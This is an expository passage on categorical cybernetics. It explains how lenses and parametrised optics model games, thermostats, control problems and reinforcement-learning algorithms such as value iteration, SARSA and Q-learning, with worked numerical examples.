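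Capucci proves for games in normal form (those given by a payoff table) that a combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when it belongs to its own set of responses. This makes equilibrium a property of the system's behaviour, so it no longer requires a separate external test.

This construction needs a map that Capucci calls the Nashator. If we treat both players' moves as one joint strategy, the feedback is the entire payoff table, and the players can consider switching together. The Nashator splits the table into one function for each player, with the other player's move held fixed. This standard way of breaking up a coalition always works, but there is no standard way to form one because its members must first agree on how to share the payoffs. In the single-agent version above, the optic that adds the payoffs fills this role.

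The result looks much like training a network.

| | Network | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | weights | strategy |
| Feedback | slope of the error | payoff of every alternative |
| Backward pass | reverse derivative | composition of the payoff function with the moves |
| What proposes a change | gradient rule | selection function |

Slopes and payoffs differ mainly when several parameters change at once. For small changes, we can add the slopes for separate weights, as in weight tying, but payoffs don't add up this way. At (D, D), each player learns that switching alone would lower their payoff by 1, but neither learns that both would get 3 if they switched together. In categorical terms, the functor for slopes is strong monoidal and the functor for payoffs is only lax, because splitting the table discards information. Capucci attributes much of the complexity of non-cooperative games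 to this loss of information. He also notes that competitive gradient descent uses a lax structure for slopes, and that its learners behave more like competitors.

### The objective comes from the modeller

Although Capucci's players reason inside the system, their payoff function u still enters from the right as a costate. He recommends supplying u only when the modeller is ready to analyse the game, since closing the system early prevents anyone from attaching further parts. The modeller also chooses the selection lens, and the same port accepts a lens for a player who maximises or for one who acts out of habit.

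Gradient descent involves a less obvious choice, which is how to measure distance between parameter values. The direction of steepest descent depends on this choice, which is why writing the same weight as p or as 2s changed the training step in the previous section.

*Cyber Kittens, or Some First Steps Towards Categorical Cybernetics* makes the same division. It treats generalised open games as two-way systems to which one can attach a measure of fitness, and adds their dynamics separately. A similar separation was useful in the Open Game Engine, a program for checking equilibria. The CyberCat Institute's *From Equilibrium Checking to Learning with the Open Game Engine* (2025) explains that the parameter port in the theory returns true or false, depending on whether the strategies form an equilibrium. To make the program learn, its developers returned a payoff instead and attached an optimiser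 that adjusts the strategies to increase it. They did not have to change how the parts of a game fit together.

Parametrised optics therefore describe how a system pursues an objective that someone has supplied. The CyberCat Institute's post *Learning with Invariant Preferences* (2024) says that a system's preferences may come from its designer or user, and gives the thermostat as an extreme case. It distinguishes a preference, which an agent's actions optimise, from a loss, which training optimises, and proposes studying how the two are related. A low training loss does not by itself show what the trained system's actions will favour.

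Inferring an objective from behaviour is also hard. If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma defect out of habit, the Nash product gives {(D, D)}, as it does for two maximisers. To tell the two cases apart, we have to change the payoffs. If the payoff for mutual cooperation were 6 instead of 3, two maximisers could settle on (C, C), where neither would gain by defecting, but habitual defectors would still defect.

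## Controllers and interaction repeated over time

A thermostat has a very simple objective, a set point, but it has to act on it repeatedly. A parametrised optic covers only one round of interaction, so something else has to keep a record of how warm the room has become. Control engineers keep that record in a state, which is whatever a system must carry from one moment to the next. Lenses can describe systems with a state without any change to their definition.

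### A state machine as a lens

A Moore machine is a standard kind of state machine. It has a set S of states, a set Y of outputs, a set Y′ of inputs and two functions:

observe : S → Y

update : S × Y′ → S

The machine's output and update functions have the form of get and put, so the machine is a lens from (S, S) to (Y, Y′), as Capucci describes it. The old state enters on the left, and the machine produces an output. An input then arrives from the right, and the new state leaves on the left.

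In a simple example, a room's state and output are both its temperature T, and its input is the heater setting. In each time step the room warms by 2 degrees if the heater is on and cools by 1 degree if it is off. The thermostat's state and output are both the setting h, on or off. Its input consists of a temperature reading and a set point s, and its next state is "on" if the reading is below s and "off" otherwise.

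Side by side, these form one lens whose state is the pair (T, h). To connect them, we compose this lens with another that has no state and only does the wiring:

get(T, h) = T

put((T, h), s) = (h, (T, s))

The get function outputs the temperature but not the heater setting. The put function sends the heater setting to the room, and the temperature and set point to the thermostat. The usual formula for composing lenses gives a single machine with the set point as its input. If the set point is 20, the temperature starts at 19 and the heater starts off, three steps go as follows.

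| Time | Temperature | Heater | Room's next temperature | Thermostat's next setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | off | 18 | on, since 19 is below 20 |
| 1 | 18 | on | 20 | on, since 18 is below 20 |
| 2 | 20 | on | 22 | off, since 20 is not below 20 |
| 3 | 22 | off | | |

The room then cools to 21, 20 and 19 with the heater off. This brings the system back to where it started, so the temperature swings between 18 and 22 forever. It overshoots partly because each reading affects the heater one step late, since a Moore machine's output depends only on its current state.

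### Composition in space and in time

The room and the thermostat run at the same time and exchange signals at every step. The stages of a decision or the layers of a network run in sequence, each starting once the one before it has produced its output. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto (2022), in *Value Iteration is Optic Composition*, call the first kind of composition "space-like" and the second "time-like". Their example of the space-like kind is control engineers' signal flow diagrams, in which the boxes are components and time is left implicit. Their own diagrams are time-like, and each box is a step.

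One of their examples is a pole balanced on a moving cart. The state consists of four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity), and the action is a force on the cart. The forward pass computes the next state. The backward pass takes the total cost of all later steps, discounts it and adds the cost of the current step. The two passes together form an optic, and ten of these optics in sequence describe ten time steps of the same system.

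The two diagrams also differ in the signal that travels backwards, from right to left. In the thermostat diagram it is physical, such as a temperature reading, while in the pole diagram it is a sum of future costs, which a planner can calculate but no sensor could measure.

Time-like composition is hard to apply to continuous time because a chain of arrows is a sequence of separate steps. The exact equations for the pole are differential equations, which Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto convert to discrete time steps and simplify near the upright position. They call continuous time a "serious challenge" and suggest assigning an arrow to every interval of time, requiring that the arrows for adjacent intervals fit together. Space-like composition avoids the difficulty because each component can be a differential equation.

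To have both kinds in one theory, we need to keep the wiring of systems separate from their histories. *Double Categories of Open Dynamical Systems (Extended Abstract)* (Myers, 2020) does this with a double category, which has two kinds of arrow. Arrows of one kind plug the variables of some systems into the parameters of others. Arrows of the other kind are maps between systems, including trajectories, steady states and periodic orbits. For example, a map from a one-state machine into another machine picks out a state that never changes, and a map from a six-state clock can pick out the thermostat's six-step cycle.

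Myers proves that behaviours of this sort compose by matrix arithmetic. For steady states, each component has a table with a row for each input and a column for each output. Each entry is the number of states that show that output and stay the same under that input. To count the steady states of a loop, we multiply matching entries from the components' tables and add the products.

The room above changes temperature whether the heater is on or off, so its table contains only zeros, and the loop has no steady state with any thermostat. If the heater also has a low setting that exactly balances the heat loss, every temperature is a steady state of the room under that input. With a new thermostat that selects "low" only when the reading is 20, exactly one product equals 1, so the loop has one steady state, at 20 degrees on low. We cannot tell from the count whether the room will ever reach that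 state.

Capucci says controlled systems need a third direction, because attaching a controller differs both from wiring two processes together and from mapping one system to another. He arranges all three operations in a triple category, whose cells are cubes. In this category, the Nash equilibria of a game are maps out of a trivial system, as are the steady states of a Moore machine. Deriving the equilibria of a whole game from its parts in this way would take three ingredients. His 2022 talk develops the first, a definition of the systems themselves.

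### The iteration functor

In their later paper on reinforcement learning, Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto leave the optic as it is and add something on its left that runs it repeatedly. An ordinary state of (X, X′) supplies an x and ignores whatever comes back. Their replacement uses what comes back. It has a state space M and two arrows:

initial state : I → M ⊗ X

iterator : M ⊗ X′ → M ⊗ X

The initial state supplies the first x and the first thing to remember. The iterator takes the remembered value and the feedback x′, and returns a new value to remember and the next x. If a costate k closes the system on the right by turning each x into feedback, then for sets and functions the two together generate an infinite sequence x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, where

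(mₙ₊₁, xₙ₊₁) = iterator(mₙ, k(xₙ))

For example, the one-weight network from the first section has a starting weight of 2, an input of 3, a target of 9 and a step size of 0.1. We let M hold the current weight p, and let k(p) = 2.7 − 0.9p be the change that gradient descent makes. The iterator adds this change to the stored weight, then stores the sum and outputs it. The weights are 2, 2.9, 2.99, 2.999 and so on, approaching the correct value of 3. If the update rule were Adam, M would also hold its running averages.

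The construction is a functor because any optic from (X, X′) to (Y, Y′) turns a loop on (X, X′) into a loop on (Y, Y′). The new iterator runs the optic's backward pass, then the old iterator, then the forward pass. Its state space is M ⊗ N, where N is the optic's residual. Within a single round, the residual lasts only from the forward pass to the backward pass. The new loop pauses between those passes, so its state must include the residual.

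To recover the thermostat, we start with the simplest loop on (S, S), which begins with a temperature of 19 and the heater off, has no memory, and returns each new state unchanged. We push this loop through the wired-up lens and close the right-hand side with a costate that always returns the set point 20. The lens describes one row of the table, and the loop repeats it to give the temperatures 19, 18, 20, 22, 21, 20, 19 and so on.

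An agent usually has an environment on both sides, which must remember things at two points in each round: after it has shown the agent an observation, and after it has responded to the agent's action. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto therefore define an iteration context with two state spaces, M and M′, and three arrows:

I → M ⊗ X

M ⊗ Y → M′ ⊗ Y′

M′ ⊗ X′ → M ⊗ X

If the agent is a rule that turns temperatures into heater settings, the context is the room. The first arrow supplies an initial temperature. The second applies the heater setting and returns feedback, such as the fuel cost. The third begins the next round.

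### Categorical work on control itself

Most of the categorical research on engineers' control problems does not use optics. In model predictive control, the controller measures the state at each time step, looks for the sequence of inputs that minimizes an objective over the next N steps, applies the first input and plans again. Hanks, She and colleagues (2023) show in *Modeling Model Predictive Control* how to build the planning problem by composition.

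An arrow from X to Y in their category, Conv, is a convex function F that gives the cost F(x, y) of going from x to y, or infinity if a constraint forbids it. ("Convex" means roughly bowl-shaped, so that any local minimum is the overall minimum.) Two arrows compose by adding their costs and choosing the cheapest point in between:

(F then G)(x, z) = inf over y of F(x, y) + G(y, z)

The Para construction adds the control inputs. Each step passes its state to the next but has its own control input, so the states are the ordinary inputs and outputs and the control inputs are parameters. The theorem is that the N-step planning problem is the one-step problem composed with itself N times, provided that the costs and constraints are convex and each state is an affine function of the previous state and control input. Hanks and colleagues see no obstacle in principle to extending the framework to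 nonlinear systems.

Suppose a room is 2 degrees too warm, a control input u changes its temperature by u, and each step costs x² + u², where x is the error at the start of the step. Two steps cost

4 + u₀² + (2 + u₀)² + u₁²

The optimal plan is u₀ = −1 and u₁ = 0, which has a total cost of 6 and leaves the room 1 degree too warm. To require a final error of zero, we compose with one more arrow, from the state to the empty interface. This arrow closes the problem on the right, much as a costate closes an optic. The optimal plan is then u₀ = −4/3 and u₁ = −2/3, with a total cost of about 6.67.

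Copying is useful here too, as it was in weight tying. A walking robot's leg must return to the same position at regular intervals. Hanks and colleagues express this by copying the state at one step and connecting the copy to the state at a later step. Their software library, AlgebraicControl.jl, takes a description of one step, composes as many copies as the user wants and passes the result to an existing solver. This saves bookkeeping, but Hanks and colleagues left for future work solvers that exploit the composite structure.

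Composition in Conv joins successive steps in time and has no backward pass. Model predictive control gets its feedback by measuring the state and planning again, which happens outside the composite. Conv describes each plan, but running the controller would still require something like an iterator.

Controllers are harder to compose than planning problems. The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is the standard optimal controller for a linear system with quadratic costs. Designing one regulator for a whole system can give a different result from designing one for each part and joining them. If two heated rooms share a thin wall, for instance, separate designs may ignore the heat that passes through it. *Characterizing Compositionality of LQR from the Categorical Perspective* (She, Hanks and colleagues, 2023) gives sufficient conditions for the two approaches to agree. To check them, one tests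 whether a certain linear system is controllable and observable (roughly, whether its inputs can steer every part of its state and its outputs reveal every part).

Engineers also often design a controller on a simple model and run it on a more detailed one. *Control Systems with Model Hierarchies* (She, Hanks and colleagues, 2026) links such models in a chain. Each link has a storage function, which bounds the difference between the two models' outputs, and an interface, which translates control inputs for the simpler model into inputs for the more detailed one. The outputs of the models at the two ends of the chain differ by at most the sum of the links' bounds.

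Their first example is a building with 12 heating zones, which they represented in five models with 1, 3, 4, 6 and 12 temperatures. They designed a controller on the one-temperature model and passed its inputs up the chain to the more detailed models. After an initial settling period, the root-mean-square difference between the simplest and most detailed models was at most 0.002°C per zone. In a second example, with three connected rooms, the difference reached 0.18°C per room. The guaranteed bound was much looser there, and its peak was nearly five times the peak of the actual mismatch. They checked the required conditions numerically along the simulated runs. For the three rooms, they note that this check does not prove the conditions hold for every possible state and input.

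Category theory contributes only a little to this result. An arrow is a list of links, composing two arrows means joining the lists, and the bound on the total mismatch follows from the triangle inequality. The rule for combining the storage functions of separate rooms comes from earlier control theory. The categorical treatment does clarify that wiring rooms together and chaining models of the same building are separate operations. Chaining models is a third kind of composition, which runs from less detail to more. *Categorical Lyapunov Theory I* (Ames, Moeller and Tabuada, 2025) gives a categorical treatment of stability, also separate from optics.

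### One framework for several kinds of system

Libkind and Myers want a single theory to cover wiring, histories and refinements. The first section described interfaces and patterns of connection, which they call interactions. Their double operadic theory adds maps between systems, between interfaces and between interactions. If the maps between component systems are compatible with a map between interactions, they combine into a map between the composite systems. Refinements, trajectories and certificates of stability count as maps.

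They argue that earlier approaches each left something out. Operads, which describe ways of combining several things into one, worked well for describing how systems are wired together. But they had no maps between systems at first, and later versions allowed maps only between systems with the same interface. Approaches based on monoidal categories required every interface to divide into inputs and outputs. The double operadic theory covers three broad families of system.

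| Family | How the parts connect | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| State machines | lenses carry outputs to inputs | Moore machines, differential equations |
| Shared variables | the parts must agree on the value of a variable | Jan Willems's behavioural approach to control, mechanics |
| Port-plugging | parts of two diagrams become one | Petri nets, stock-and-flow diagrams |

The thermostat belongs to the first family, because each of its wires has a direction. Two water tanks joined by a pipe fit the second family better, because they have the same pressure at the join and neither tank sends it to the other.

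Libkind and Myers illustrate port-plugging with epidemics. In one Petri net, an infected person and a susceptible person become two infected people. In another, an infected person becomes a recovered one. Treating the infected populations in the two nets as the same population gives the standard model of an epidemic with recovery. A map that merges "recovered" with "susceptible" then leads to a simpler model in which people can catch the disease again.

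In this theory, lenses are one of several ways to connect systems. The thermostat and the room are two interacting systems, and the controller has no special status.

### How close this comes to an engineer's controller

In control engineering, a controller is a system that reads measurements from a plant and sends it signals, designed so that the loop meets a specification. A parametrised optic represents the boundary between controller and plant as a parameter port, which is where the thermostat attaches to the room. Capucci bases categorical cybernetics on this boundary and on the idea that controllers can have controllers of their own, as when a person adjusts the thermostat's set point.

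Optimisers fit the same pattern. The gradient-descent lens is a Moore machine because its state and output are the weights and its input is a change in the weights. Adam is also a Moore machine. A thermostat and an optimiser therefore attach to the same port in the same way.

They control different kinds of system, though. A network computes its output from only the current weights and input, whereas a room stays warm after the heater goes off. Much of control engineering deals with plants that retain their state in this way, where a correction takes effect late or continues for too long, as in the thermostat's swing between 18 and 22. Parametrised optics can describe these plants once we add states and iteration, but the programme's best-developed examples, networks and one-shot games, do not have this difficulty.

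The word "parameter" also covers things that engineers distinguish. It can mean a heater setting that changes at every step, an input in a plan, or a policy that stays the same until a learning rule revises it. Engineers would call the first two control signals and the policy a control law. Revising a control law while the system runs is adaptive control, the branch of control theory most like learning.

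The definition doesn't specify what the controller must achieve. It doesn't require the loop to be stable or to hold its set point when someone opens a window, and engineers have results about what a controller must contain to do so, such as the internal model principle. Reversing the thermostat's rule, so that it turns the heater on only when the room is too warm, gives another lens with the same ports. Starting from 19 degrees with the heater off, this thermostat would never turn the heater on, and the room would cool by a degree at every step.

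## Value iteration and reinforcement learning as composition of optics

The reversed thermostat lets the room cool forever because no part of the system scores its rule against a better one. Scoring a rule means adding up its results over time, usually in a Markov decision process, which has a set S of states, a set A of actions, and a reward and next state for each state and action. The next state may be random, but its probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy π picks an action in each state.

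A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state under π is the total discounted reward from following π from there on:

V(s₀) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Everything after the first term is γ times the value of the next state. We can therefore start from any guess V and improve it by looking one step ahead:

V′(s) = r + γV(s′)

This is the Bellman update, where r and s′ are the reward and next state that result when the agent follows π in state s.

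In an example process with two states and γ = 0.5, state 1 leads to state 2 with reward 0, and state 2 leads back to itself with reward 1. If the initial guess is 0 for both states, the updates go as follows.

| Updates | V(1) | V(2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Limit | 1 | 2 |

State 2 has value 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. The same rewards arrive one step later from state 1, so its value is half as large, or 1.

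### The Bellman optic

In 2022, Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto showed that this update is a composition. Each policy gives an optic from (S, ℝ) to (S, ℝ), where ℝ is the set of real numbers:

forward pass: s ↦ (r, s′)

backward pass: (r, v) ↦ r + γv

The forward pass takes the current state to the next state and stores the reward as the residual. The backward pass works as it did in the cart-pole example, with rewards in place of costs.

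A value function turns states into numbers, so it is a costate of (S, ℝ). Attaching the optic in front of it gives another costate, the improved value function V′. For example, if V = (0.5, 1.5) and the input is state 1, the forward pass stores 0 and outputs state 2. The value function returns 1.5, and the backward pass gives 0 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, as in the table.

Attaching n copies in front of the zero function gives the discounted reward of the next n steps. Each new copy goes on the left and handles the earliest step. The true value function is the limit as n goes to infinity.

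The optic above is a composite of two optics. The first attaches the policy's action to the state and passes numbers back unchanged. The second describes the decision process and takes a state and an action as input. Composing them in the opposite order gives an optic on state–action pairs, whose costates are Q-functions. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Most of the learning methods below estimate Q instead of V.

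So far the policy has been fixed. Suppose the agent in state 1 can either "go" to state 2 with reward 0, as before, or "stay" in state 1 with reward 0.4. In state 2 both actions keep the agent there with reward 1. (Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto assume that the same actions are available in every state. Dropping that assumption would take something like the dependent lenses described earlier.)

Policy improvement chooses, in each state, the action with the highest r + γV(s′). Value iteration alternates this step with the Bellman update.

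| Round | Staying in state 1 | Going to state 2 | Choice | New values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | stay | (0.4, 1) |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | stay | (0.6, 1.5) |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.75 | go | (0.75, 1.75) |
| 4 | 0.775 | 0.875 | go | (0.875, 1.875) |

After three rounds, the chain consists of the optic for "go", two copies of the optic for "stay", and the initial guess. Policy iteration, a related method, repeats the Bellman update until the values converge, and only then changes the policy. Always staying makes state 1 worth 0.8, while going would be worth 1, so the method switches to "go" after one comparison.

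### Chance forwards, expected payoffs backwards

Now suppose "go" succeeds only 80 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves the agent in state 1 with no reward. If V = (0.5, 1.5), the update for state 1 has to average over both outcomes: 0.5 × (0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.65.

The state now moves at random, but the number that comes back is an expected value, so we need a mixed optic, whose two passes belong to different categories. The arrows of the forward category are Markov kernels, which assign to each input a probability distribution over outputs. The objects of the backward category are convex sets, in which one can take weighted averages, and its arrows are affine maps, which preserve those averages. Halving, for example, is affine. With weights 0.8 and 0.2, the average of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1.3, and half of that is 0.65, which is also the weighted average of 0.75 and 0.25. Squaring does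 not preserve weighted averages, so it could not serve as a backward pass here.

The choice of categories limits which problems can be modelled exactly. In one example from the 2022 paper, a saver receives a normally distributed income, earns interest and decides how much to consume. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto use a category of affine functions with normally distributed noise, because these turn one normal distribution into another. A rule that the bank balance can't fall below zero is not affine, so they let the balance go negative. They keep the limit on consumption by imposing it when the saver chooses the best action, which happens outside the category.

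### Learning from samples: SARSA

In reinforcement learning the agent doesn't know the transition rule or the rewards and has to learn from experience. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto conceded at the end of the 2022 paper that their treatment of one reinforcement learning method, Q-learning, made no real use of optics. They returned to the problem in 2024, with SARSA as their simplest case.

SARSA keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state and action. The agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r, arrives in state s′ and picks its next action a′. The initials of this sample (state, action, reward, state, action) give the method its name. The entry for (s, a) then moves part of the way towards a target:

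Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α(r + γQ(s′, a′))

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1.

The earlier construction doesn't cover SARSA, because attaching an optic to a value function replaces the whole function, while SARSA changes only the entry determined by the sample. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto make the sample a parameter and have the operator return a target for that entry instead of a new table. Their construction has three steps.

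The first is a parametrised lens from (1, S × A × ℝ) to (S × A, ℝ), where 1 is a set with one element:

forward pass: (s, a, r, s′, a′) ↦ (s′, a′)

backward pass: (s, a, r, s′, a′), v ↦ (s, a, r + γv)

The lens looks up the value of the next state and action, then returns a target labelled with the entry to change. The parameter port returns nothing backward, because a sample is a record of what happened and cannot be adjusted.

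The second step applies a functor, K, that sends each interface to its set of costates. It sends a lens to the function that attaches the lens in front of a costate, so it reverses the direction of arrows. The costates on the right of this lens are Q-tables, and those on the left are single labelled targets. The functor therefore gives

((s, a, r, s′, a′), Q) ↦ (s, a, r + γQ(s′, a′))

In the third step, this function becomes the backward pass of another lens, the model, whose forward pass turns the Q-table into a policy. The model's right-hand side connects to the agent's parameter port, where it supplies the policy and receives the sample. On the model's left, the iteration functor from the previous section stores the Q-table and applies the learning rate. A parametrised lens is now part of another lens that sets a parameter.

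Suppose the table has Q(1, stay) = 0.6, Q(1, go) = 0.5 and 1.5 for both actions in state 2, and let α = 0.5. A greedy agent in state 1 would stay. Learners usually explore by occasionally choosing a random action, so suppose this one chooses "go", earns 0, and then picks "stay" in state 2. The inner lens outputs (2, stay), the table returns 1.5, and the target for (1, go) is 0 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. The entry moves halfway to the target, from 0.5 to 0.625. This is above the 0.6 for staying, so the model's next forward pass produces a greedy policy that chooses "go" in state 1.

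The sample contains two actions, so the full diagram has two copies of the agent. The first supplies (s, a, r) and the second supplies (s′, a′). Both copies get their policy from the model, much as two copies of a discriminator share weights under weight tying.

### Where the other algorithms fit

The model's backward pass takes two inputs, the current estimate and what the agent returns. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto distinguish the main families of algorithms largely by which of these inputs each uses.

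| Method | From the current estimate | From the agent | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming | all of V | nothing | expected r + γV(s′), for every state |
| SARSA | one entry of Q | s, a, r, s′, a′ | r + γQ(s′, a′) |
| Q-learning | the entries of Q for s′ | s, a, r, s′ | r + γ × the largest Q(s′, a′) |
| Monte Carlo | nothing | a whole episode | r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … |

Dynamic programming, which includes value iteration, needs no experience because it uses a known model of the process. Monte Carlo methods learn from experience and don't need a model. If an episode goes from state 1 to state 2 and ends after two rewards of 1, the target for (1, go) is 0 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, whatever values the table contains.

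SARSA and Q-learning differ when the agent explores. With the original table, suppose the agent stays in state 1, earns 0.4, and then picks "go" at random. SARSA uses the entry for the action the agent picked, so its target is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. Q-learning uses the best entry for that state, so its target is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Q-learning is called "off-policy" because the policy used to compute its target differs from the one that produced the experience.

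The lens in SARSA's first step reads one value from the table, but Q-learning has to compare several. Q-learning's target function still fits in the model's backward pass, though as an ordinary function rather than the image of such a lens.

Actor-critic methods train an actor, which is a neural network that chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the value of each state. The critic's backward pass returns r + γV(s′) − V(s), the difference between the one-step lookahead estimate r + γV(s′) and the current estimate V(s). The actor's backward pass multiplies r − V(s) by the gradient of the logarithm of the action's probability, which makes actions that did better than expected more likely. In the actor's formula, r must be the total discounted reward from s onwards. With the immediate reward, the formula would make "go" less likely, because "go" earns nothing at first.

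Deep Q-networks replace the table with a neural network, and the optimisers described earlier then attach on the left of the model. The table update is a gradient descent step on the squared gap between Q(s, a) and the target, but only if we treat the target as a constant. The target actually contains another entry of the same table, so the backward pass isn't the true derivative, though it is still useful, as with the straight-through estimator.

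Changing the environment gives other standard problems. If there is just one possible action, the agent only predicts values. If the agent's actions never affect the next state, the problem is a bandit. In offline learning, the environment replays recorded experience regardless of the agent's actions.

Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto regard the range of methods covered as strong evidence that their approach is natural. However, the model accepts any function from an estimate and a sample to a target, even one that always returns 0, which weakens this evidence. They define Bellman operators only by example and set convergence aside. In a companion post, Rodríguez Sakamoto, writing as Riu (2024), describes the aim more modestly as capturing the algorithms' "modularity and specification via typed interfaces".

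### Why choosing the best action is not an optic

Policy improvement turns a value function into a policy. An optic that did this the way the Bellman optic improves values would have to go from (S, A) to (S, ℝ), so that attaching it in front of a function from states to numbers would give a function from states to actions. The 2022 paper left open whether such an optic exists. In 2024, Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto answered that it does not.

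For ordinary functions, an optic is a lens, whose get function sends each state to a single state. The value function returns one number for that state, and put has to choose an action using only this number and the original state. But in round 3 of value iteration, the choice in state 1 depends on two values. The agent goes because going is worth 0.75 and staying is worth 0.7. It would stay if V(2) were 1.3 instead of 1.5, which would lower the value of going to 0.65, or if V(1) were 0.8 instead of 0.6, which would raise the value of staying to 0.8. Since a lens looks up only one of these values, no lens can make this choice correctly in every case.

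Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto describe the obstacle in terms of coevaluation, the operation that turns a process with an open input into a function. Policy improvement requires coevaluation over actions, so that argmax has a function to maximise, and again over states, so that the result is a policy. A functor that only attaches optics to costates cannot produce this.

Hedges's translation of learners into games had the same limitation. Capucci's remedy for games was to send back a whole payoff function, which suggests a similar remedy here. A lens could output the next states for both actions, receive two numbers and choose the better action. But it would then need two copies of V in parallel on its right, and ordinary composition provides only one.

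The title *Value Iteration is Optic Composition* (2022) is therefore accurate for only half of each round. Given the policies "go", "stay" and "stay", the values after three rounds are a composite of three optics and the initial guess. Finding those policies requires an argmax between compositions. In the paper's text, the claim is only that value *improvement* is composition, and the argmax is a separate operation on a pair (π, V).

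In the later scheme, the model's forward pass can use argmax to turn a Q-table into a greedy policy. Argmax enters as a ready-made function, just as selection relations entered games from outside. Optics describe how the consequences of a decision feed back to it, but they take the comparison of alternatives as given.

### The coalgebraic account

Feys, Hansen and Moss (2018), in *Long-Term Values in Markov Decision Processes, (Co)Algebraically*, had already described decision processes with coalgebras instead of optics. A coalgebra is a function that unfolds a state into what happens next. For a process under a fixed policy, it maps each state to a reward and a distribution over next states. In the two-state chain, it sends state 1 to (0, state 2) and state 2 to (1, state 2). An algebra works in the opposite direction, combining a reward x and a later value y into x + γy. The value function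 is then a map V for which unfolding a state s, applying V to what comes next and recombining with the algebra gives V(s).

The same two operations appear in the Bellman optic as its forward and backward passes. The coalgebraic account describes the final answer as the solution to an equation, whereas the optic describes one step and specifies how to place it before another, which may use a different policy or set of states.

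Feys and colleagues build boundedness into their categories to ensure that the Bellman equation has a unique solution. Suppose that the discount factor γ is 0.5 and each state in an infinite row leads to the next, with no reward anywhere. The values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on satisfy the equation at every state, but so does a value of 0 everywhere, which is the only bounded solution.

Maximisation is a problem here too, for a different reason. The general theorem of Feys and colleagues extends results from deterministic to random processes, provided that the operations involved respect averages, which taking a maximum does not. Suppose that an agent is equally likely to be in a state where its two actions are worth 2 and 0 or in one where they are worth 0 and 2. If it can see which state it is in, it can get 2 either way. If we average the action values first, both actions are worth 1, so the maximum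 is only 1. The theorem therefore covers the value of a fixed policy but not the value of the best policy, for which Feys and colleagues argue directly that the Bellman equation has a unique solution.

They give a new proof that policy improvement, the step that optics leave out, never makes a policy worse. The proof is based on the same contraction argument that guarantees unique values. Their example is a startup that can save or advertise, with a discount factor of 0.9. If it always saves, the poor but famous state has a value of 14.88. Saving in that state leads to states with an average value of 16.53, while advertising leaves the firm where it is, so policy improvement keeps it saving there.

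Feys and colleagues gain a way to derive a property of the whole, such as boundedness, from properties of its parts. They say that they prove nothing new about decision processes themselves. A shorter account, *(Co)Algebraic Techniques for Markov Decision Processes* (Feys, Hansen and Moss, 2019), reports pilot results for stochastic games, where several players influence the next state.

Later work extends this approach to learning from samples. Mahadevan (2025) points out in *Universal Reinforcement Learning in Coalgebras* that Feys and colleagues did not study this case. *Universal Decision Learners* (2026) expresses the maximum within the theory by using a category in which the largest of finitely many numbers is their limit, a standard categorical construction. The paper acknowledges that this does not provide a way to estimate values from data. In *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for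 Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang (2026) turns the chain of optics into a loop by feeding the value output by a one-step process back in as its future value. Like the Bellman optic, the loop requires a fixed policy, and Zhang does not offer a new algorithm.

### The same recursion without categories

Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, ask why the Bellman equation has the form it does. They derive it from three conditions:

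- Dynamics: the next state depends on the past only through some summary that the agent can update.
- Return: the total reward breaks up into the first step's reward and the return from the remaining steps.
- Aggregation: the way of summarising uncertain outcomes is compatible with both, so that summarising step by step gives the same result as summarising everything at once.

Enlarging the state can often satisfy the first two conditions. For instance, if opening a door earns a reward only when the agent has picked up a key, the state has to include whether the agent has the key.

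Expected value satisfies the third condition, but other summaries may not. Suppose a cautious agent scores a gamble by the average of its worst half. A first coin toss leads to a second toss that pays 0 or 4, or to one that pays 2 or 6. The four payoffs are equally likely, so the worst half, 0 and 2, averages 1. Working backwards, the agent scores the second tosses 0 and 2, then scores the first toss 0, the worse of the two. The ordinary recursion therefore fails, giving 0 instead of 1. Rosas and colleagues show that shifting probability toward bad outcomes can sometimes restore the recursion. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) instead changes how rewards combine, treating the discounted sum as one way of folding a list.

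The mixed optic has a particular version of each of the three conditions built in. Its forward pass carries a state that summarises the past, its backward pass adds one reward to the discounted value of what follows, and its affine maps ensure that expected values combine correctly.

Rosas and colleagues also cover maximisation, using a family of averages with an adjustable number β. The average approaches the expectation as β approaches 0 and the maximum as β grows without limit. For two equally weighted actions worth 0.7 and 0.75, these limits are 0.725 and 0.75, and the average is about 0.731 when β is 20. An agent that maximises over actions and averages over chance uses both limits, while other settings give agents that are cautious or partly randomise. The optimality equation follows from the three conditions if the aggregation and the rule for combining rewards also preserve order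 and some policy attains the best value.

They call the categorical literature "the natural mathematical home" of their framework, but present it in elementary terms so that researchers in control and reinforcement learning can use the results. They say the same structures could be presented categorically, and leave that for later work. For a single decision process, their conditions explain both the Bellman update and the maximum without optics.

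## Speed, stability and convergence: what the diagrams leave out

Suppose a learner has a single parameter p and its error is p². The slope of the error is 2p, so a gradient step of size η changes p to p − 2ηp. Every step therefore multiplies p by the same number, 1 − 2η.

| Step size | Multiplier | Repeated steps from p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | p falls below 0.1 after 114 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | p falls below 0.1 after 11 steps |
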